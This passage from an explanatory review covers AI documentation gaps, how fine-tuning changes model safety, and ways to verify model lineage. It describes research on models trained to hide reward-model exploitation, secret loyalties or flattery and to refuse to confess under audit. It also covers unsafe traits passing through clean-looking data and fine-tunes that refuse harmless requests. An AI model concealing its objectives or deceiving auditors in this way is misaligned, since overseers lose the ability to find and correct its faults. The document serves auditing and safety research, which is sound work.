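Training data was the weakest area. Five of the criteria cover the size of the data, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild it. The companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. Excluding IBM, which met all five, the average was about 8%. The average was 31% on a separate set of criteria about how companies acquired their data.

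Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to disclose little about their data. IBM's score shows that a company can still choose to disclose this information. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which placed second and third. Business customers have more use for this information than individual chatbot users do, and more bargaining power to obtain it.

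All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six have not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A hospital using one of those models could learn from the log that the model had changed but still not know which version it was running. Seven companies disclose which other models theirs derives from. A reviewer would want to know if a model was trained partly on another model's output, because it can pick up the other model's faults.

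Companies were more open about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM provided enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

The average score fell to 40.69 from 58 in the 2024 index, but this overstates the change in disclosure because the team replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter, and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The models date from about May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise because the EU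 now requires a public summary of it.

Mamirov and colleagues assessed large developers more cheaply, scoring 50 models automatically for less than $3 in total. Their software searches the web for each item on a list, and three language models then classify the information as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. Companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

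The biggest losses were on safety topics. The list gives four points each to deceptive behaviour, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and child safety, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 148 points (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucination and 116 (58%) on child safety.

Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14%. The teams may have scored different xAI models, but their lists also emphasize different things. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 questions to the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and xAI satisfied at most three of those. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points to safety tests and critical risks. They also don't report checking the language models' scores against human ones, so some of the high scores could come from lenient judging. Anyone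 who quotes a developer's completeness score should therefore also say what was on the list.

### AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products with tools, five mainly operated a web browser or computer, and 13 were platforms for businesses to build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test how the agents behave.

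They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Business platforms had the worst safety documentation, with 66% of those fields empty, and chat products had the best, with 44% empty.

Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a reviewer would at best have documents about the underlying model, which don't cover the tools and permissions the agent's developer added.

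The family of models an agent uses is fairly easy to find. Most agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, except those from Chinese developers, which run their own. But each family contains many models with different test results, so the family name is a poor substitute for the version. On nine of the business platforms, customers can choose between models from several providers. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates sales and support work, automatically selects from OpenAI's models. A Breeze customer would have to find out which model handled a task before they could read the right system card.

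Documentation of deployment configurations was uneven. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only nine had documented isolation, such as a sealed-off virtual computer. Nine had no documented guardrails. On the business platforms, customers set many of the permissions themselves, so no public document could fully describe the finished agent. If the hospital built its ward assistant on one of these platforms, it would have to record those permissions itself.

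### Where the gaps are

The main figures from the AIBOM study and the two indexes compare as follows:

| Record | Hugging Face models | 13 large developers | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 39% name a dataset | 15% of questions on data properties met | Not counted |
| Version | A version in every record | At least six have no published versioning protocol | Mostly GPT, Claude or Gemini models |
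| Fine-tuning history | Not counted | Seven disclose the models theirs derives from | Not counted |
| Deployment configuration | Not counted | Covered mainly by a question on the system prompt | Nine have no documented guardrails |
| Safety tests | 10% have a safety-risk assessment | Four published risk results at release | Five have published internal results |

Records on Hugging Face are weakest on safety, those from large developers are weakest on training data, and those for agents are weakest on tests of the finished product. The ward assistant could have all three weaknesses, since a small supplier might take an open-weight model from a large developer, fine-tune it and sell the result as an agent.

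The data results in the first row aren't directly comparable, although Hugging Face looks better than the large developers. A model on Hugging Face counts as documented if its page names one dataset, which may be only the small set used for fine-tuning. The questions for large developers cover everything that went into the model. If the ward assistant's supplier named its 30,000 examples but said nothing about the base model's data, it would pass the Hugging Face test and could fail all five questions for large developers.

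Of all the records in the table, fine-tuning history has the least evidence about how completely it is published. The index of large developers comes closest to measuring this, but a company can get credit for naming a parent model without listing the later rounds of training. None of these studies measured how often public records list each round with its data and the checkpoint it produced. The hospital needed that information to find out that its tests were out of date.

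### Presence, truth and silence

All these researchers recorded whether information was present. They did not check whether a named dataset was the one the developer used, which in most cases would have been impossible without access to the training run. A developer therefore gets the same credit for declaring the wrong base model as for declaring the right one. In a milder version of the problem, HubSpot mentions that an outside firm tested the security of Breeze, but has not published the method or the results.

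The counts also don't show whether the documents are current. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update a model's documentation after a major update to the model. This is plausible, but their study looked at each model at one point in time, so it can't show how often this happens. A researcher could partly measure how often documentation falls behind by comparing the dates on which developers changed a model's files and its model card.

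An empty field doesn't prove that the developer has no record. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the transparency index's 100 questions as proprietary, which suggests that it has records it doesn't publish.

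In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they used the reports to publish facts that had not been public. They may also be more open in general. On six items that anyone could verify from public material, such as a change log or downloadable weights, they averaged 4.6 and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so a good part of the overall difference probably comes from information that already existed but had not been public.

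Researchers sometimes miss information that is public. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 of the 100 questions per company, and missed information that people had found for eight. The team combined the results, but a hospital with one overworked reviewer would probably miss more.

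None of the researchers measured whether more complete documents lead to better reviews, which is the most important limit of this work for a safety review. Nobody gave reviewers fuller and thinner records of the same system and counted the hazards they found. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing an effect when they added the 42 model cards, but they measured downloads, which rose moderately. People may download a well-documented model because it is easier to use, whether or not they read about its limits.

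A record with a higher score can also be less useful. The list that Mamirov and colleagues use gives seven points to the training dataset, two to the model's version, and one each to its version history and the models it depends on. The ward assistant's supplier could leave out all four and still score 89 out of 100. The hospital's committee would have a document full of test results on jailbreaks and cyberattacks, but wouldn't know that the training examples came from adult wards or that the supplier had retrained the model after the hospital's tests.

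## Experiments on unrecorded changes and on reviewers' access to records

Leaving a round of training out of a model's records matters more if that training can change the model a lot. Researchers have measured such changes mostly by fine-tuning small open-weight models and counting how many harmful requests the models then fulfil. A few other researchers have tested whether people or programs examining a model find more when they have better information or tools, but hardly any of these tests involve documentation.

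### One recipe, several models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained 150 checkpoints to measure how much a safety score depends on details that a developer might not record. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two public collections of general instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca so that both had 14,624 examples. Each run made five passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after every pass. The team repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that set the chance elements of training. This produced 100 checkpoints, and the other 50 came from a variant in which Llama learned from its own answers.

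The team tested each checkpoint with 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as those for insults, fake news, help with crimes and unqualified medical advice. Another model judged whether each reply gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the checkpoint fulfilled.

Both models became substantially more harmful after training on either dataset, although neither dataset contained anything about safety. Models made by the same recipe also scored differently. The largest gap was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the models' answers, because the same model can score differently when the test is repeated.

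A training history could correctly list the base model, the dataset and the number of passes and still fit both of those models. Suppose the ward assistant's supplier loses the checkpoint and trains a new one with the same recipe. The history would look the same, but the hospital's test results would be for a model that no longer exists. Recording the seed would help someone repeat the run, but a hash of the weights is more useful to the hospital because it would show that the file had changed.

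Temperature, the setting for how random the output is, also affected the scores of the fine-tuned Llama models, which were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. The Llama scores for different seeds overlapped so much that a team testing only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. One fine-tuned Llama model responded with a rebuke when a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then produced xenophobic abuse when given the same request again.

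A single score reported without the temperature or the number of repeats is therefore weak evidence. Fraser and colleagues recommend reporting all training and generation settings, repeating the measurements, and testing every setting that users can change. If the supplier tested the ward assistant at temperature zero and the hospital's technicians later raised it, the tests would not cover the system as used on the ward.

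Models trained on Llama's own answers were much less harmful than those trained on the answers that came with the two collections, although the questions and the training procedure were the same. The content of the answers therefore seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. A record that named only the set of questions would not distinguish the two versions, so records should also name who or what wrote the answers.

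Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness fell below that of the original model. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during training or when the model answers, and the training log did contain a reference to a safety evaluation. Customers can't record such measures in any detail, so if OpenAI changed them, a customer could repeat the same fine-tuning and get a less safe model without knowing why.

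These results come from small models and one English-language benchmark, which measures willingness to help more than actual harm. For example, when a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, one Llama model replied with a muddled prediction about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an assistant looks up drug doses. Still, the results show that training on harmless material can change unrelated behaviour, so the hospital can't assume that a new round of training changed only what the supplier intended.

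### Harmless data, uneven losses

The effect varies greatly with the kind of data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it for one of three ordinary tasks. They measured how often the result complied with harmful prompts, averaged over three test sets:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With earlier safety examples mixed in |
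|---|---|---|
| 5,000 maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 programming tasks | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 sentences from film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% |

For the right-hand column, the researchers added safety examples equal to 5% of the task data and penalised the model for changing its responses to them. This reduced task performance slightly. On maths, for example, the share of problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

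On the maths task, two models differed only in 250 extra examples and the training method, but one complied with two-thirds of the harmful prompts and the other almost never complied. A record that listed only "5,000 maths problems" would describe both, so a short entry can omit changes that have a large effect. The exact percentages may not carry over to current products, because LLaMA2-7B is an old model and the team's own safety training was probably less extensive than a large developer's.

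The timing of a test matters too. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the safety of Qwen3-8B while they fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from Dolly, using a scoring model to rate its answers. The rating fell from about 5.0 to about 4.0 early in the run, then dropped sharply to below 1.0. The scale has no natural unit, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. But because most of the fall came late, a developer who tested an early checkpoint and released the final one would have overestimated the released model's safety.

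The number of training examples is a poor guide to their effect. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples and raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%. With 100 random examples from the same source, the rate was 13%. Reddy and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of a public training collection of 939,343 examples. Models trained on the rest kept most of their abilities, and the success rate of an automated attack on them fell by up to 22%.

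Reddy and colleagues also point out that content filters struggle to catch the examples responsible, because the text looks harmless. Even if the ward assistant's supplier ran a filter over its 1,200 short answers, had a nurse read every one, and honestly recorded that the file contained nothing dangerous, the hospital would still need to test the resulting model.

These are laboratory results, so it is fair to ask whether models that people actually share show the same losses. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public fine-tunes of two small models from the Llama and Qwen families on 15 benchmarks. They compared each one with a reference model from the same family that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points, where a positive number means that the fine-tuned model did worse:

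| Model | Apparent purpose | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling tools | −18.47 | −8.16 | +29.65 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling tools | +5.65 | −4.31 | +1.69 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling tools | +1.09 | +4.89 | +0.89 |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | +13.45 | +15.76 | +9.01 |
| code-instruct | Programming | +3.05 | +2.13 | −12.59 |

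Models with the same purpose changed in different directions. Qwen3-1.7B-FC became much better at refusing harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones. Models whose cards included safety notes ranged from barely changed to sharply changed. Han and Takahashi conclude that the task label and safety notes on a model card can't replace measurement.

The average changes are modest. The Llama group did 4.9 points worse on harmful requests, but it includes Meta's original model from before it was trained to follow instructions. The other seven did about 3.1 points worse on average. The Qwen group improved by 0.7 points. Han and Takahashi chose models partly for their informative model cards, so poorly documented models may behave differently.

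An unrecorded change can therefore remove one hazard and create another. If the ward assistant became more cautious after retraining, it might give fewer wrong doses but refuse to answer in an emergency. A hazard analyst who knew about the retraining would have to check for both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reviewers cannot always tell what a model will learn by reading its training data, so a copy of the data is not always enough. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, based on experiments on subliminal learning, that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait.

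Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those replies without telling it anything about wolves, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. A copy that had not been fine-tuned mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while the student did so in up to 50.4%.

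A reader who checked all 10,000 replies would see only numbers. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and the student acquires the preference as it learns to make the same choices. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to places where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. When Schrodi and colleagues left those places out of the training, the effect disappeared.

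The origin of the data therefore matters as well as its content. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments that separated the teacher from the data, and concludes that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer while the data controls its size. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. To judge the risk, a reviewer would need to know which model wrote the data, what instructions it had, and whether that model shares a base with the one under review. If the record doesn't show whether they share a base, the reviewer might be able to find out with a lineage test.

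The ward assistant's AIBOM states that the supplier's staff wrote the 1,200 short answers. Suppose a staff member had instead asked another model to draft them and then corrected the doses. The file would contain the right doses, and a pharmacist could approve every line. But the entry would omit that a model drafted the answers, the one fact that could alert the hospital to this kind of transfer.

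Some of the later work concerns more serious traits than a fondness for wolves. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that unsafe behaviour passed from one AI agent to another even though the researchers had applied safety measures to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes transfers on seven new tasks. It warns that a model that became harmful during development could pass that tendency on to later models through data that looks clean.

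Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about how robust the effect is. They attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

*W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA*

Here *W₀* is a grid of original weights, *B* and *A* are two much narrower grids that training adjusts, and *α* is a number that scales the correction. The rank *r* sets how narrow the two grids are. If *W₀* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 8 contain only 64,000 in total.

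Transfer was usually strongest at a middle LoRA rank and weaker above and below it. In the larger Qwen model they tested, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results. The seven new tasks suggest that the effect is fairly general, though it could still depend on training settings.

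The transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one version, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student at rank 8 with a prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, and then tested it with three prompts:

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| The same ChatGPT prompt | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| A prompt telling the model that it is Qwen | 0.9% |

Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that subliminal learning is fragile. But it also gives reviewers a reason to be careful, because a test with the wrong prompt would have missed a trait that appeared in nearly every answer with the right one. The hospital runs its assistant with one fixed prompt. If the supplier fine-tuned the model with that prompt and an outside tester left it out, the test could miss behaviour that nurses would see. A fine-tuning history should therefore include the system prompt used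 in training.

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait and then looked for it in the student. The experiments don't show how often harmful traits pass between models in ordinary commercial work, where nobody plants the trait or knows what to look for.

### Searching for a planted flaw

The best-known test of what reviewers gain from inside information is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the set-up. The first team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams could use behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability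 tools, which examine the calculations inside a model.

Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

This is some of the most direct evidence that reviewers find more when they can look into a model's history, but it is thin. There were only four teams, and the one that failed had neither the data nor the model's weights, so we can't tell how much each one helped. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The successful teams also had samples of the data itself. A model card or an AIBOM would normally contain a description at most, and nobody tested whether a description would have been enough.

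Later researchers replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which allows far more trials. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

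The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that stronger ones have since overtaken. In each run, it questioned one of the versions and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The team ran it 16 times on each version with each set of tools, or 896 times for each set. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
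|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model that wrote many forced beginnings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the target's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Better tools helped a great deal, but extra information sometimes made the results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues write that a tool could produce useful evidence and still fail to help if the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. Human reviewers could have the same problems with a long system card. If so, a complete record would help only those who had the time and skill to use it.

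The investigator's success also depended on how the team had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs on models trained on documents, depending on which method had been used to train them not to confess. The same tool helped less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also gone through the more effective training against confession. An auditor who had the fine-tuning history might therefore know which tools to try and how much to trust a search that found nothing. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its 13 sets of tools included the training data or any document about the model's history.

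The planted flaws also make the task easier than a real review in some ways. The investigator was looking for a behaviour known to exist, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. Hospital staff don't know how many hazards their assistant has, and they would have to spend time on each false alarm. However, they may be looking for hazards that no model was trained to hide, which could be easier to find than a secret loyalty.

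### Helping people write records

Bhat and colleagues studied documentation by changing how people write it. They built DocML, a tool for data scientists who work in computational notebooks, which mix program code with notes. DocML shows the sections of a model card, including one on ethics, in a panel beside the notebook. It explains what belongs in each section, links the section to the relevant code, and warns the user about empty sections before export.

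The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had used notebooks and had each shared at least one model. Eight worked with DocML and eight without it, and the researchers reminded both groups about model cards beforehand. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete model card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, then about 20 more to build a new model and update the card again. The card didn't match the notebook in three places: the software library, the training settings and the description of the data. The researchers didn't tell participants about these errors, but encouraged them to improve the card's accuracy.

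| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without it (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added content on ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The tool may have led people to write about subjects they would otherwise have left out. Three of the eight participants with the tool noted that the model used race and ethnicity or other sensitive features, compared with none of the eight without it. One of the three also discussed its effect on two groups of people. But the numbers are very small, and Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.2 for the difference. One of the three also had a technical problem and could open DocML only at the end of the second task, so the tool had little chance to influence what that participant wrote.

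DocML made no visible difference to accuracy. The two groups together fixed 19 of the 48 errors, or about 40%, although they had access to the code. The participants had a lot to do in 40 minutes, and a reviewer looking for errors would probably catch more. Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to rely on readers to notice false entries, and a hospital committee usually can't compare a supplier's card with the code.

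The tool did help with consistency. Most people without it corrected the model card but left the matching notes in the notebook unchanged, so the two documents disagreed. Most DocML users avoided this because the tool kept the card's text inside the notebook. Several people without DocML also scrolled through the notebook repeatedly to find the code that a section described, while most DocML users followed the tool's links. These links could help developers keep records current, but an hour-long experiment can't show whether people would maintain them for a year.

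Bhat and colleagues studied people who write records and didn't ask anyone to use the finished cards in a safety review. The study therefore didn't test whether a card with a section on ethics helps a reviewer find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have varied how complete an AI system's documentation was and then counted the hazards that safety reviewers found. The auditing game came close, but it varied access to the model and its data. *AuditBench* varied the tools, and the DocML study varied the help that writers received.

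Such a trial would be feasible because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, training data and investigator. Another team could give the investigator the same model and tools but vary the records across three groups of runs: an accurate fine-tuning history, the same history with the last round missing, and a history with a false entry. The records would have to describe the training data as a supplier might, without including the conversations, which would reveal the answer. The runs with a false entry would be particularly useful, since a false entry could lead an investigator to stop looking sooner than a missing one would.

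A trial with human reviewers would cost more. Suppose each reviewer analysed the ward assistant, and a full record helped them find one more hazard on average. If the number of hazards found varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of 1.5, each group would need about 36 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The DocML study had eight people in each group.

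## Checking a model's origin and version

Because a false training history can look like an accurate one, reviewers need evidence that is independent of the supplier's account. The best evidence comes from software that logs each step of training as it happens. If nobody kept such a log, reviewers can compare finished models to estimate which came from which. They can also send prompts to a running service and test whether its answers are consistent with the model the provider names.

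### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The ward assistant's AIBOM contains a SHA-256 cryptographic hash, which is 256 bits long whether the file is a one-page prompt or many gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The hash doesn't show who made the file, so the supplier also needs to provide a digital signature. The supplier signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that the file hasn't changed since. If the private key is stolen, the check is no longer reliable, because the thief can sign any file in the supplier's name.

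An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a specific step on specific inputs. For a round of fine-tuning, it would list the hashes of the base model and training files, the training settings, and the hash of the resulting weights. It therefore links the weights to the inputs used to produce them, whereas a signature on the weights alone links them only to a signer.

### The chain from dataset to ward

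Attestations form a chain when the output hash in one appears as an input hash in the next. A full chain for the ward assistant would have three links:

| Link | What the attestation lists | What it proves, if the signer is honest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to base model | Hashes of the training files and the base weights | These files went into the run that produced these weights | Whether the data is accurate, lawful or suitable |
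| Base model to fine-tuned model | Hashes of the base weights, both fine-tuning files and the new weights | The new weights came from this base and these two files | What the model learned from the files |
| Fine-tuned model to served model | Hash of the weights that the server loaded | The server loaded the fine-tuned weights | The system prompt, tools and filters, unless the attestation covers them too |

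The hospital would benefit mainly from being able to detect a break in the chain. Suppose the supplier attests to the training on 30,000 adult-ward examples, later trains the model on the 1,200 short answers, and installs the result under the old label. Comparing version labels would reveal no change, but the hash of the installed file would not match that of the attested step's output. The hospital would therefore know that something changed after that step, though not what.

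A chain of records can also begin after the base model was trained. If the base model's developer published only the weights, the hospital can show that its assistant descends from that file but can't prove what went into it.

More seriously, a signed attestation, like a signed SBOM, can be false. The supplier could sign one that lists the 30,000 examples as the only input and the retrained weights as the output. Every hash would match a real file, but the recorded history would be wrong. The hospital couldn't detect the false record by repeating the training, because the same procedure with a different random seed produces different weights.

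A hash also would not reveal that another model had drafted the short answers, because it is computed only from the text.

### Having someone else watch the training

A supplier can't easily falsify a training record if someone else produces it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that produces such records. An engineer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes every input and output, and records the software environment. It then signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and an attestation in the format of in-toto, an open framework for documenting the steps in making software. A reviewer can later upload a model file and compare its hash with the one on record.

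For small jobs on a single machine, producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Larger files take longer to hash, but the time would still be tiny compared with weeks of training.

The platform's main drawback is that it gives developers less freedom. It currently handles only classification and regression tasks in one machine learning library, TensorFlow, so the ward assistant's supplier couldn't use it. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would sign for poisoned or biased data as long as the files were in a valid format.

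*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on hardware instead of a neutral platform. It runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from everyone with access to the machine, including its operator. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement, so someone elsewhere can verify what ran.

Each attestation in Atlas contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. A verifier first checks the signatures and compares each file with its expected hash. It then checks that the right software ran in the protected environment, and finally follows the chain of attestations back as far as its policy requires. The attestations go into a log that repeatedly combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until one value remains. Altering an old entry would change that value, so the alteration would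 be detectable.

Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in protected environments with less than 10% overhead. That overhead seems acceptable for a medical product. The main weakness is in covering the graphics processors that do most of the computation in training large models. Atlas protects data on its way to and from them, but support for attesting to what happens inside them was still limited.

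*Laminator* (2024) applies hardware attestation to the kind of facts that developers put in model cards. Its prototype uses SGX, Intel's protected environment, to produce attestations about a model's properties. A verifier checks them against certificates from the chip's manufacturer and combines them into a verified "property card". With a system like this, the hospital could receive a test score tied to particular weights instead of an unverified number from the supplier.

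Vandendriessche and colleagues object that protected hardware adds cost, ties users to particular manufacturers, and has a history of side-channel flaws, which let attackers infer secrets from clues such as timing. Spoczynski and colleagues leave those attacks out of scope. The alternative is to trust whoever runs the training platform and guards its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. For the hospital, the choice between protected hardware and a trusted platform probably matters less than having someone other than the supplier vouch for the training run.

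### Working out a model's parents afterwards

When a model comes without attestations, researchers look for traces of its ancestry in the model itself. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, so the fine-tuned model usually keeps some resemblance to its parent. But resemblance alone doesn't show which model came first, and a reviewer needs to know the order to trace an inherited fault.

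Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test a claimed parent and child by doing arithmetic on their weights. If *P* is the parent's weights, *C* the child's, and *S* the weights that the parent had before its own training, they build a third model with weights

*D = S + P − C*

The third model should contain whatever the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. All three models receive the same test inputs, and their responses are converted into vectors (lists of numbers). If the child was fine-tuned from the parent, its vector and the third model's should add up to roughly the parent's. The claim that the child came from the parent is accepted if the match is close enough.

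The theorem behind the method proves that a model derived from the claimed parent must pass the test, but only experiments support the claim that a model with a falsely claimed parent will fail. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for classifiers, image generators and language models, including cases where someone had tried to disguise a model's origin.

Shang and colleagues also address false claims that present a model's grandparent as its parent. The ward assistant's supplier might make this mistake innocently, by naming a well-known base model when it had started from a stranger's fine-tuned copy. To check, the hospital would need the weights of both models, suitable test inputs, and the parent's initial weights. A developer that publishes its finished weights may not have published the initial ones. They imagine a trusted authority that obtains the evidence through legal channels,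 which is more plausible in a copyright dispute than in a hospital's purchasing decision.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, don't need the weights. They need the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which some APIs return. (An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.) Training on a text makes a model assign it a higher probability, and the model's children tend to inherit that increase. For two models *A* and *B* and one fine-tuning task, they calculate

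*d(A → B) = average of [L(B) − L(A)] over the task's examples*

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a model gives to the correct answer. A positive *d* means that *B* fits the task better than *A* does. With invented numbers, the ward assistant's family might look like this:

| From *A* | To *B* | *d* on adult-ward answers | *d* on short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
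| Base model | First fine-tune | +0.6 | 0 |
| First fine-tune | Second fine-tune | 0 | +0.4 |
| Base model | Second fine-tune | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Second fine-tune | First fine-tune | 0 | −0.4 |

The first fine-tune is the best candidate for the second's parent, because the fit improves on exactly one task between them. The fit improves on two tasks between the base model and the second fine-tune, which suggests that a generation is missing between those two. A negative number suggests that the order is backwards. Ogawa and colleagues' main method, TRACE-Edge, uses these patterns to score every ordered pair of models and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

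In a test on 25 trees made from three base models and seven tasks, the method identified the correct parent for 74% of the models when the actual training examples were used as tests. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models, so the traces are real. But a tree of that size would still have one or two wrong parents on average, so a reviewer could use the results to question a supplier's account but not to overturn it.

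The trees were also simpler than real ones. Every model had a single parent and was trained on one new task with the same settings, and no model was missing from the set. Real developers also merge models, which gives the merged model two or more parents.

The most serious limitation for a safety review is that the verifier has to know all the fine-tuning tasks in advance. If the supplier never mentioned fine-tuning the model to give short answers, the hospital would have no examples to test for it. TRACE-Edge can put known rounds of training in order, but it isn't designed to discover a hidden one.

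### Testing what an API serves

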